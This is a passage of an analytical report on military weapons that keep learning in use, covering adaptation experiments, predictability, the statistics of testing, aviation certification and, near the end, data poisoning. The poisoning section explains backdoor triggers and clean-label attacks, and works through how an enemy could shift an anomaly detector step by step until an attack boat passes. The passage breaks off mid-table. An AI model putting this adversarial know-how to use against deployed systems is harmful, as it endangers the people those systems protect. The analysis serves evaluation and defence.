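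SAIL-ON's tests were closer to the military question. The evaluators kept their surprises secret from the ten teams that designed the adaptive agents. They gave an adaptive agent and a fixed one the same series of tasks and introduced a change partway through. One of the scores was:

*adaptive agent's performance ÷ (adaptive agent's performance + fixed agent's performance)*

If the adaptive agent won 60 games after the change and the fixed agent won 20, the score would be 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 would mean that adapting brought no advantage. Holder and colleagues report that fixed agents usually did not recover, but that some still performed well because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed. A more robust frozen model can therefore sometimes be used instead of one that keeps learning.

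*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly against three standard opponents. It won 76% of games under normal rules and between 61% and 94% under eight of nine kinds of rule change. Under the ninth, it won only 29%, while the best rival team's agent won 43%. Both agents were adaptive, so these figures do not show how much either gained from adapting.

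For a military test, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues sorted possible battlefield surprises into SAIL-ON's categories (*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, 2023). Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues then tested HYDRA, a planning program, on simulated air strikes against a radar station defended by surface-to-air missiles (*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, 2023).

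Suppose HYDRA plans for an enemy missile range of 40 kilometres, sends an aircraft past the launcher at 50 kilometres and loses it. A planner that kept the old figure might send the next aircraft to the same place. HYDRA compares how the battle was expected to end with how it actually ended, and an unexpected loss produces a large mismatch. It then tests changes to a short list of assumptions, such as missile ranges and areas of bad weather, to find the one that best explains what happened. After raising the missile range to 50 kilometres or more, it can plan a safer route.

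Chao and colleagues report that the simulators' standard planners failed completely when surprises occurred, and they present this as evidence that adaptive methods are necessary. But HYDRA changes its model between battles, so the result supports quick updates between missions more than learning in flight. Comparing HYDRA with a standard planner that engineers had corrected after the same battle would be a harder test.

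Results from physical machines are scarcer. In 2019, researchers at the University of Southern California built a robotic limb that could learn a walking task after five minutes of random movement, according to DARPA. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, reports that its uncrewed boat stayed in a safe zone for 94% of a test run under AI guidance, against 63% under a human pilot without AI. The test compared AI with manual control, so it does not measure a gain from learning during operation.

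### The shortage of ground truth

The most serious difficulty is how little ground truth combat provides. A drone that crashes into its target destroys itself just when it might have found out what the target was. In Chao and colleagues' simulation, the program could learn from a news report that it had destroyed something on the no-fire list, but in a real war such a report might come days later or be wrong.

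The feedback that does arrive is also one-sided. Suppose a drone films 200 vehicles and its recogniser labels 20 of them as tanks. The operator checks those 20 and finds that 5 are decoys, so the recogniser can learn to reject similar decoys. Nobody checks the other 180, and if 10 of them were tanks under new netting, the recogniser gets no signal that it missed them. It may become better at rejecting decoys without getting any better at finding camouflaged tanks. An operator who watched all the video could mark some of the missed tanks by hand, but this would take much of the labour that the recogniser was meant to save.

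With so few labels, it is also hard to tell whether an update has helped. If a recogniser gets 7 out of 10 checked vehicles right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. An update that raised its accuracy from 60% to 80% might look like no change.

The shortage of reliable labels is worst under jamming, where the case for learning in flight looked strongest. Jamming that cuts a drone off from its developer often cuts it off from its operator too, so nobody can correct the drone's labels. Its model may then be out of date and have only its own guesses to learn from.

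### Learning without labels, and where feedback is quick

Advocates have two main replies. One is *self-supervised learning*, in which a system takes its training signal from the data instead of from human labels. Holder and colleagues expect it to play a larger part in future systems. For example, a drone might recognise a tank clearly at close range, then trace it back through the video and use the earlier, blurrier frames as further examples of a tank. It could learn to recognise tanks through desert dust this way without human labels, because dust changes only how a tank looks. The method is much weaker against deception. If the drone mistakes a good decoy for a tank at close range, it will also label all the earlier frames wrongly.

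Limited computing power on board is a further obstacle. One training step on a neural network takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running it once, and needs extra memory for the intermediate results. To avoid forgetting, the system may also have to store old examples and keep training on them. Baker and colleagues did not measure computing requirements, so their results do not show whether such systems could run on a small drone. Engineers can reduce the computing and memory needed by changing only a small part of the model, as Haigh proposes for jammers, or only a few assumptions, as HYDRA does.

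The other reply is to restrict learning to functions where feedback comes quickly. Holder and colleagues found a basic difference between recognition tasks, where someone has to supply the right answers, and tasks where an agent gets feedback as it acts. A drone with a damaged propeller can measure within a fraction of a second whether it turned as commanded and adjust its controls without a human label. The Defense Science Board suggested logistics as an early application for a similar reason. Experts who know the order and the available stock can readily judge a supply plan. This reply is more convincing, but it mostly leaves out target recognition, the function that new netting and decoys disrupt.

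## Does learning in use make a weapon less predictable?

Learning in use almost always makes it harder to predict how a weapon will respond to a particular object. But it can make the result of a mission easier to predict if it keeps the weapon accurate when conditions change. Whether it does depends mostly on the feedback the weapon learns from. In long experiments, image recognisers that learned only from their own guesses mostly ended up worse than recognisers that never changed.

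### Several meanings of "predictable"

UNIDIR published its main study of the subject, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), that September, during a session of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. In the press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), the institute said there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Holland Michel starts from two separate demands, that a system do what people expect (predictability) and that it do so for reasons they can follow (understandability).

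He also distinguishes two senses of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may never have failed a test, but the people who launch it don't know what is down there, so they can't say which way it will turn. A commander often cares more about predicting the overall result, such as whether the map will be finished by noon.

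Predictability is also different from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is right or wrong. A recogniser that misses every tank in snow is unreliable, but a crew that knows about the fault can predict it. One that finds 90 out of 100 tanks in all weathers is fairly reliable, although nobody may be able to say which ten it will miss.

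Understanding a system helps people predict it, but either is possible without the other. Someone can understand the one-parameter toy recogniser completely and still not know what it will report in the next valley, because that depends on what is parked there. A crew can also predict a neural network that no engineer can explain, because they have watched it handle thousands of similar cases. Crews mostly rely on this kind of experience to predict a system, and it works only as long as the system stays the same.

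*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the 2020 study's conclusion that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. Both depend on who uses the system and where, so even a weapon that does not learn in use may be predictable to one crew in one region but not to another crew elsewhere. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists the study's recommendations, which include a common vocabulary and standard measures for grading both qualities. Without these, two governments can both call a weapon predictable and mean different things, a problem that has since come up in the treaty negotiations.

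Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a system, or between several systems, can produce feedback loops, and that machine learning may make this more likely. One common safeguard is software that its designers can inspect and alter, but Spazian and colleagues report that it is unclear how well this would prevent hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, particularly those with "self-optimization routines".

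### How learning adds unpredictability

To predict how a frozen recogniser will classify an image, a tester needs to know the image and the parameters the recogniser was deployed with. If the recogniser keeps learning in use, the tester also needs to know which images it has learned from since, what labels went with them, and in what order it saw them.

The order in which a drone meets objects matters even in the toy recogniser. Suppose two drones start with the parameter at 0.40 and meet the same two objects, a decoy with a heat contrast of 2.0 and a real tank with a contrast of 2.1. Both drones receive the correct label for each object.

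| | Parameter after first object | Parameter after second object | Score for a new object with contrast 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy first, then tank | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.73 |
| Tank first, then decoy | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.68 |

The threshold for reporting a tank is 0.70, so the first drone reports the new object and the second ignores it. Nothing went wrong on either flight, and the drones' experiences differed only in their order. A drone can encounter ten objects in more than 3.6 million orders. Most would probably lead to similar parameters, but nobody could test them all.

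Identical drones also drift apart because they encounter different things. Reliable labels narrow the gap between them, but it can grow quickly if the drones label what they see themselves. Suppose one drone's parameter is at 0.40 and another's is at 0.42, and both see a tank with a contrast of 1.7. The first scores it 0.68, too low to classify it as a tank, and the second scores it 0.71, which is high enough. If an operator gives both the correct label, their parameters move to 0.427 and 0.444, and the gap shrinks slightly. If each drone instead treats its own answer as correct, the first parameter drops to 0.342 and the second rises to 0.444, so a single image makes the gap five times as large.

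The crew's experience also goes out of date. Suppose a commander has used a drone on 50 missions and knows that it mistakes fuel lorries for tanks at dusk, so she keeps it away from supply roads in the evening. Further learning might stop the drone making this mistake, so that her precaution is pointless, but also make it mistake buses for tanks in the morning, which she would have no reason to guard against. A new software release can cause the same problem, but somebody can warn her about the release.

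The ethicist Wendell Wallach, addressing CCW states in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, called it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own algorithms. He also argued that the risk rises with the power of the munitions. That is a good reason to narrow his objection, since a blanket rule would treat a drone that relearns how to fly with a damaged propeller the same as a missile that relearns what counts as a target.

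*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that weapons exposed to complex data may adapt in ways their designers did not anticipate, and gives "grokking" as an example. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to handle new ones well. This is surprising, but it happens during training, so it could occur in the field only if the weapon were still training there. Grokking is therefore little evidence that a frozen weapon would behave unpredictably.

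Learning during use does not make a weapon random. If the drone logs every image and label in order, an engineer can usually rerun the updates afterwards and arrive at the same parameters. But that helps an investigator more than a commander, who has to decide before the mission. A weapon may also learn so little, or about so narrow a function, that almost all its responses stay the same. So although tests of the delivered version are not enough to predict a learning weapon's responses, how far those responses will move depends on the design.

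### Why a frozen weapon can still surprise its crew

*Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, a Future of Life Institute essay on how hard it is to predict weapons that use machine learning, describes a hypothetical weapon that fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house with no snipers inside and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that snipers were unlikely to use the house, because glare from a nearby glass building spoiled the view when patrols passed. The case could equally support letting weapons learn during operations, since the weapon erred because it lacked local knowledge that the soldiers had gained by being there.

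A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image, but it can still fail without warning when conditions differ from those in its training data. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) describes a fictional surveillance drone whose vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages. The drone strays across a tense border, and the neighbouring country may mistake this for an attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems in general are liable to failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate, because real-world data will differ from the data developers could collect.

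Adaptation might make a weapon's overall performance more predictable, even if its individual decisions become less so. The recogniser discussed earlier finds 90 tanks out of 100 when it is current and 60 when it is out of date. A commander who doesn't know whether the enemy has new netting can't tell which figure to plan on. If a learning recogniser found close to 85 in both cases, it would find slightly fewer tanks than an up-to-date one, but she could plan with much more confidence. She would know less about which tanks it would miss, because the 15 might be of one kind on Monday and another on Thursday. Similarly, when a drone adapts to a damaged propeller, its new control settings are hard to guess in advance, but its flight path is easier to predict than if it had kept the old settings.

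*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a chosen indicator in a given context, and accepts that they don't always need to anticipate a system's full behaviour. For a supply drone, the share of parcels that arrive on time may be enough. For a weapon, an average is a poor substitute for knowing about particular cases. A recogniser's overall accuracy might stay at 85% while it goes from misidentifying lorries to misidentifying ambulances, and a commander who saw only that figure would not notice the change.

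Once a crew discovers that a frozen model fails in snow, they know this for as long as they use that version, and they can warn every other crew that has it. A discovery about a model that keeps learning may apply only to their own drone, and only for a while. However, drones whose models have learned different things may not all be fooled by the same decoy.

The reply establishes that a constant model can have unpredictable results and that a changing model could have more predictable ones. The second point is only a possibility until someone shows that the learning keeps accuracy steady.

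### Recognisers that adapted until they got worse

The closest experiments come from *test-time adaptation*, in which a trained recogniser adjusts itself to the images it receives in use, without labels. One common method trains the recogniser to be more confident. If it gives an image a 60% chance of being a tank and a 40% chance of being a lorry, the update pushes it towards 70% and 30%. This helps when its first answer is usually right, because the recogniser adapts to the new lighting or camera. But it can also easily become fully confident by giving every image the same answer.

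Early tests mostly used one fixed kind of disturbance. In *RDumb* (2023), Ori Press and colleagues tested the leading methods over much longer periods, using streams of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as noise and blur, that gradually changed from one kind into another. All but one of the methods eventually did worse than the same sort of recogniser left frozen, including some designed specifically to avoid such a collapse. Simply restoring the original parameters at regular intervals matched or beat the leading methods.

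The timing of the collapse matters as much for predictability as its size. A method can beat the frozen recogniser at first and fall behind it later, so testers running a short trial would see the benefit and miss the harm. A crew who saw their drone improve in its first hours could reasonably trust it more just as it was getting worse. A military camera could plausibly produce a long stream, since at 30 frames a second it records a million frames in a little over nine hours. Many of those frames would be almost identical if, for example, the drone circled one convoy, and several of these methods are known to have difficulty with repetitive input.

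Press and colleagues tested only common kinds of image damage, and nearly all the methods they studied were of an older design. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same long-run problem on two other image collections: ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of familiar objects, and DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and other styles. The paper also covers several newer methods that should in theory have prevented the problem. They use a *mean teacher*, a second copy of the model that supplies the labels and changes much more slowly than the copy that is learning, the student.

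A slow teacher may not be enough, because the student's parameters gradually replace its own. Suppose that at each step the teacher's parameters become a weighted average, with 99.9% of the weight on their current values and 0.1% on the student's. After 1,000 steps, the original parameters still make up 37% of the teacher, but after 5,000 they make up less than 1%. If the student has been learning errors all that time, the teacher has absorbed them too and passes them back as labels.

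The 2026 paper therefore confirms the finding and extends it to newer methods. It also offers a partial fix, a modified method called IT, and reports that it performs about as well as periodic resetting without the need to choose an interval. Resetting has the drawback that accuracy falls sharply just after each reset. Recognisers that learn from their own guesses have tended to collapse over long runs unless something restrained them, but engineers now have several ways to do that, so it would be wrong to cite the 2023 result today as proof that adaptive recognisers must collapse.

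### Losing the ability to learn

Those recognisers had no reliable labels, but a second group of experiments found a decline even when the labels were always correct. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of small tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler model with no hidden layers.

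Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. The network became worse at learning new tasks, even though they were no harder than the old ones. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. The group published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024 that also covered reinforcement learning.

The 2023 paper's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, makes the usual small corrections to the network's parameters and also keeps resetting a few selected units to new random values, so the network always has some unused capacity for learning. This solved the problem in the paper's image experiments. Researchers have since proposed other remedies but have not agreed on a cause. Among the works that *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) draws on, one attributes the problem to a "spectral collapse" inside the network, another points to the curvature of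 the error that training is meant to reduce, and a third describes neurons that go dormant. The 2026 paper tries to predict plasticity from theory, which would be useful to a military that wanted warning before a system stopped learning well.

A unit that updated its drone every night would need about five and a half years to make 2,000 updates, and few of them would involve a completely new task. Loss of plasticity is therefore more of a concern over a system's service life than during one mission. It still weakens the argument that adaptation makes results predictable, because that argument depends on the weapon adapting as well in its third year as in its first. A crew that had seen the weapon learn about new netting in four hours might plan on four hours again and find that it now took ten.

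The remedy can also make a drone less predictable. Because it resets units at random, two drones with exactly the same experience can end up with different parameters unless the engineers fix and record the random numbers.

### From photographs to weapons

The percentages from the ImageNet experiments can't be carried over to a weapon, because a military recogniser may differ in ways that could make a collapse less likely. ImageNet consists largely of ordinary internet photographs, and a recogniser for it chooses among 1,000 categories. A military recogniser may use infrared or radar, look for a handful of vehicle types, and get corrections from an operator. Its designers may also let only one layer learn, or stop the learning when the recogniser's confidence looks wrong.

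The benchmarks also don't test deliberate interference by an enemy. UNIDIR distinguishes such interference from "common corruption" of data, mild or severe, which it lists as one of the ways AI systems fail by accident. Adding fog to a photograph is a reasonable stand-in for bad weather or a dirty lens, but a poor one for a decoy designed to make the recogniser confidently wrong. The benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well systems that learn from their own guesses would perform against an enemy trying to deceive them.

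A drone that cannot reach its operator and treats its most confident answers as correct adapts in much the same way as the recognisers that Press and colleagues tested, even if its camera is different. The experiments are therefore good evidence against assuming that a weapon will stay accurate because it adapts, though they are weaker evidence about weapons that get quick and accurate feedback.

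They also compare average accuracy, and a commander would want to know about individual drones as well. A more direct test would give 20 units a copy each of the same military recogniser, let each copy learn for a month in its unit's area, and then test all 20 copies on the same images. The number of images on which the copies disagreed would measure how much they had diverged, and the images would show whether they disagreed about lorries or about ambulances.

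## Can a system that keeps changing be tested?

Testers can examine a system that keeps changing, but they have to test how it learns as well as the version first delivered. That takes far more trials, most of them in simulation, and the results would reveal little about how the system behaves when an enemy feeds it misleading data. Pentagon guidance allows for tests of the learning process but sets no standard for passing them. Civil aviation has started with models that stop learning before they enter service.

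### What 3,000 clean trials show

Acceptance testing assumes that troops will use the same item that testers examined. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence. Developmental testers check a system against its technical specifications, and operational testers then check whether typical crews can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. Testing is complete when the system reaches its last milestone, full operational capability. The assumption that the item stays the same is nearly true for hardware, because mechanics replace worn parts with ones made to the same drawings.

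Suppose testers want to know how often a frozen recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. They show it n civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, it has a 1 − p chance of getting one vehicle right and a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting all n right. The testers look for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

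*p ≈ 3/n*

If a recogniser makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials, testers can state with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 0.1%, because a recogniser with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. A fleet that films 50,000 civilian vehicles could still misidentify nearly 50 of them without exceeding the 0.1% limit.

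The calculation only works if the test vehicles resemble those the recogniser will meet in use, and if the trials are independent. Showing the recogniser 3,000 video frames of one lorry would count for little more than a single trial. The error rate also has to stay the same throughout. If the recogniser learns during the test, the testers may end up with 3,000 versions and one trial of each. They can switch learning off, but then their result applies to a version that will start changing once a crew switches learning back on.

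### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose analysts adjust the recogniser overnight so that it can find tanks under new netting. The new version has its own error rate, and the old version's 3,000 error-free trials do not set a limit on it. The analysts can run the new version on the same 3,000 recorded images, which is a form of *regression testing*, a check that an update has not broken something that used to work. If the new version also makes no mistakes, and nobody used those images to train it, the same 0.1% limit applies to its error rate.

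In Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, one developer cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies. But the developer's tools measured a model's accuracy without the aircraft and crew around it. Live trials are much slower. The 412th Test Wing, a main Air Force flight-test unit, flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, so 3,000 trials at one per mission would occupy the whole wing for about a year and a half.

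The old images also don't show the new netting, so passing a test on them doesn't show whether the update works or what else it changes for vehicles under nets. The analysts need new images with reliable labels, which are scarce in war. They can save some labour by running both versions on the same new footage and checking only the vehicles on which the versions disagree, which might be 20 out of 10,000. But they will miss any vehicle that both versions get wrong, and a more useful update will usually change more answers, leaving more to check.

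Repeated testing can also let a bad version pass. Suppose a unit tries 20 candidate updates, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 3,000 fresh images. There is a 64% chance that at least one will make no errors by luck. If the unit installs whichever one passes, it can no longer claim 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

In-mission learning makes even the number of possible versions unmanageable. Suppose an operator corrects the recogniser during a flight by labelling objects "tank" or "not a tank". Each correction doubles the number of possible versions, so there are 1,024 after 10 corrections and more than a million after 20. Testing all of those at 3,000 trials each would take over 3 billion trials. Testers would not need to try every version, because most would behave almost identically. But in a network with millions of parameters, they have no simple way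 to tell in advance which versions differ in a way that matters.

### Testing the learning procedure

Testers can instead evaluate the whole learning procedure, including the starting parameters, the update rule, the source of the labels and any limits on change. Each trial is then a complete *learning history*, meaning everything the system encounters over a period and every label it receives.

To run such a trial, testers would start with the delivered version, let it learn through a simulated month of missions, and freeze the result. They would test the frozen version on images of 3,000 civilian vehicles and record whether it made any mistakes. They would repeat this with different weather, terrain, vehicles and operator errors, so that each simulated month gave the system a different history. If 300 histories all produced a version that passed, the 3/n rule would support the claim that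 fewer than 1% of such histories lead to a version that fails. That would take 900,000 image tests as well as the simulated learning, which is a lot of computing but not an impossible amount.

Testers would need to report the spread of results across the histories as well as the average, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose one history in 2,000 produces a recogniser that mistakes every civilian vehicle for a tank, and the others produce perfect ones. The average error rate is 0.05%, which meets the 0.1% limit, but one unit would have a drone that gets every civilian vehicle wrong. Testers would also need to search for the worst cases, for example by giving the system a month of nearly identical footage, a run of false labels, or a sudden move from desert to snow. The histories would have to last as long as real use, since a learning recogniser may start to get worse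 only after a long time.

The procedure also needs *stopping conditions*, which determine when the system must stop learning or return to an earlier version. For example, a drone could carry 200 labelled images, test each new version on them, and reject the version if it made more mistakes than the previous one. Testers would need to know how often this check caught a bad update, how long that took, and how often it rejected a good one. The check would miss any kind of error that the 200 images didn't reveal. Pre-approved change plans and run-time assurance could further limit the damage from bad updates, but testers would have to examine those limits too.

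Even excellent results from simulated histories would not show how the system behaves when the enemy chooses what it learns from. The 3/n rule treats histories in use as random draws from the same source as those in the test. Suppose one simulated history in a million teaches the recogniser to ignore a certain kind of tank. Testers who ran 3,000 random histories would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering that history. An enemy who discovered it could stage it on purpose, however rare it was in the simulator.

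The National Academies recommended that the Air Force set up independent *red teams*, groups that attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. A red team could search for harmful histories much more efficiently than random testing would. Finding none, however, would show only that this team had failed with the time and methods it had. An enemy can also choose a frozen model's inputs, so the 0.1% limit does not hold against a deliberate attack on a frozen model either. But an attack on a learning model can also change how the model responds to every later input.

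### What military testers have concluded

The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that most current AI models "do not learn by themselves in the field", and it mainly considered models that developers retrain and reissue. It concluded that if a fielded system keeps changing as it learns, testing has to continue too. For systems that can cause lethal effects or lead directly to them, it agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that testers should run an operational test on every substantive update before it reaches the field. It called this a "mini-OT" and thought a realistic simulation could be enough. It expected most later versions to need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed.

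This could work for central retraining and some overnight updates, but not for in-mission learning, which leaves no pause for testing. Even overnight updates would be difficult at present. The committee found that operational units had no staff, equipment or formal duty to monitor, retrain or recertify models. Units near the front have little bandwidth for sending data back, so they would probably need people who could retrain and retest models on the spot.

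The committee did not set a fixed amount of testing, writing that the amount needed would always depend on context, including how urgent the need was, the risks of acting and of not acting, and how much the new version differed from the old one. That is reasonable, but it also lets the users who most want an update argue for less testing.

Current American rules come closer to testing a learning procedure. Department of Defense *Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers may examine a model's learning algorithm separately, and they must take into account that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. Their plans must state when and how often models train, including during test events, and which regression tests follow. The plans must also support monitoring after fielding and a return to an earlier version. However,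 the manual does not specify how many training runs to examine or how much the resulting models may vary. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. One remedy it offers is *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of software. These may be useful for narrow limits, such as a maximum turn rate, but the chip maker NVIDIA had told the National Academies that no known formal method could demonstrate that an AI system was correct.

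### Why civil aviation starts with frozen models

Aviation regulators have long dealt with failure rates that testing alone cannot establish. They expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a century of flying for 10,000 airliners at 3,000 hours a year each. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and checked the system.

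With a machine-learning model, much of this evidence concerns the training data and how developers used them. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, has been working on a planned standard that would cover data management, model design, verification and certification. The committee is focusing first on offline supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. This choice makes sense because a certifier can examine a finished dataset, whereas the data for online learning do not exist yet when the aircraft is certified.

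Progress has been slow even on this easier case. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing by SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting of the American aviation regulator, gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publishing the standard. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's list of its AI working group's projects, gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what the standard would lack for reinforcement learning.

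The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is basing its rules for AI in aviation on Issue 02 in its series of concept papers, which covers software that assists people or works with them. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation. A proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during the operation. Neither addition requires a model to learn in service.

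Experienced certifiers chose to start with systems that do not learn in flight, and were still working on those in 2025. A military that wanted to field a learning weapon therefore had no finished civil method to borrow. This does not prove that an aircraft system that learns in flight could never meet civil standards. The certifiers' choice also has no legal force for European military aircraft, which fall outside EASA's remit, and a military might accept more risk in wartime than an airline could.

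### Are frozen systems tested any better?

Defenders of learning systems can reply that tests of frozen systems are also inadequate. No test range reproduces the conditions of a war, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The National Academies considered it certain that fielded models would meet conditions missing from their training data. A frozen recogniser that passed 3,000 trials in Nevada therefore has no proven error rate in a snow-covered city under artillery fire.

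The criticism is correct, but frozen systems can make up some of the shortfall after fielding. Suppose 100 drones carry the same frozen recogniser, and each flies 30 missions in the war without misidentifying a civilian vehicle. That gives 3,000 clean missions by one version in real conditions, enough to support a claim that its error rate is below 0.1% per mission. If each drone had been learning separately, the combined record would support only a claim about the average of many versions. One drone's 30 clean missions would show only that its error rate was below about 10%, and even that assumes it stopped changing before the first mission.

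This advantage exists only if someone can confirm that the missions were clean, which is often impossible in war. It also shrinks when the enemy changes quickly. If new decoys appear every week, a frozen recogniser's record from last month no longer predicts next week's performance very well, although crews still know which version they have.

The reply therefore narrows the gap between frozen and learning systems only where conditions change so fast that evidence about a frozen system soon goes out of date. Elsewhere it mostly lowers the standard for both. Advocates of learning would need to put both systems through the same simulated surprises and show that the learning one made fewer serious errors, in its worst runs as well as on average. This would be easiest for functions such as flying with a damaged propeller, where engineers can simulate many kinds of damage. It would be harder for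 target recognition, because they would have to simulate decoys that the enemy has not invented yet.

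## Can an enemy teach the system the wrong lesson?

An enemy who controls some of the data that a system learns from during operations can mislead it, and researchers have done this in experiments on computer networks and image recognisers. The danger grows with the share of the data that the enemy supplies, which may be very large over enemy-held ground. Most defences make the system learn more slowly or more selectively, so it loses some of the speed that was the reason for letting it learn during operations.

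### Fooling a model and changing it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *evasion* from *poisoning*. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with the model's training.

A recognition model that keeps learning during operations is still training at the front, so anyone who can put an object in front of its camera can add to its training data. A frozen model's training ends before it gets there. Hiding a tank from a frozen model with netting is called evasion. The model's parameters stay the same, and it can still find the next tank that has no netting. If a model that is still learning sees the netting and then starts to miss tanks without it too, the enemy has poisoned the model.

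Freezing a model doesn't rule out poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Central retraining also draws on recordings from the front, which include whatever the enemy chose to show. But the developer's analysts have time to examine those recordings before issuing a new version, and nobody has that time during a mission.

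An enemy can teach the system the wrong lesson without access to its software or labels. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker supplies the examples but does not control how they are labelled. Even correctly labelled examples can do harm, as when the toy recogniser learned from one heated decoy and then missed a real tank. An army that knew this would happen could put out decoys to cause it.

*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse at nearly everything, perhaps so much worse that its crews stop using it. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal this kind of attack, but a unit at war has few reliably labeled examples for measuring accuracy.

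*Targeted poisoning* changes a model's answers for a few chosen objects. An enemy could use it to make a drone miss one type of missile launcher while still finding tanks, so the crew would not notice. In a *backdoor* attack, the model learns to make a mistake whenever a certain trigger appears. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a painted mark might work as a trigger on vehicles.

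An enemy could also try to make a drone attack the wrong things, for example by teaching it that buses are tanks. In NIST's terms, this and hiding a launcher are both integrity violations, because the model gives the output the attacker wants. The difference still matters for a weapon, because an operator who approves each strike might recognise the bus and refuse, but she will get no request to approve a strike on a launcher that the drone never reported.

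### How far an enemy can shift an average

One of the simplest learning systems is a detector that keeps a running average of normal measurements and raises an alarm when a new one is too far from it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can move such an average. They studied computer networks, but the same arithmetic applies to other measurements.

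Suppose a sensor guards a naval harbour. Passing boats average 10 knots, and the sensor raises an alarm for any boat whose speed differs from the average by more than 5 knots. It learns from every boat that raises no alarm:

*new average = old average + (boat's speed − old average) ÷ n*

The number n determines how long past boats keep affecting the detector's average. If n is 200, each new boat moves the average 1/200 of the way toward that boat's value.

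An enemy wants to bring in an attack boat at 20 knots, which would set off the alarm today. He first sends a harmless boat at 15 knots, just inside the limit. This raises the average by 5 ÷ 200, or 0.025 knots, so the next boat can travel at 15.025 knots without setting off the alarm and raise the average by the same amount again. If no other boats pass, the average reaches 15 knots after 200 of these boats, none of which sets off the alarm, and the attack boat gets through.

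An enemy who supplies all the data can shift the average by i/n times the alarm distance, which is 5 knots here, with i inputs. A detector that keeps all its data is harder to shift, because each new boat counts for less as the record grows. Kloft and Laskov show that i inputs can shift its average by at most ln(1 + i/n) alarm distances. If the record started with n = 200 boats, the enemy would need at least 344 more to shift the average by 5 knots. A shift of 15 knots would take over 3,800, compared with 600 for a detector that discards old data. But a detector that keeps all its data also adapts very slowly when ordinary traffic changes.

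Ordinary traffic limits the attack by pulling the average back. Suppose one boat in ten belongs to the enemy and the other nine average 10 knots. The enemy's boat pushes the average up by 0.025 knots, and each of the others typically pulls it back by one two-hundredth of the distance it has moved. These effects balance once the average has risen by about 0.56 knots, and sending more boats in the same proportion won't move it further, apart from chance variation. If the enemy supplies a share s of the traffic, the limit is:

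*largest expected shift = s ÷ (1 − s) × alarm distance*

| Enemy's share of traffic | Largest expected shift | Fastest boat that raises no alarm |
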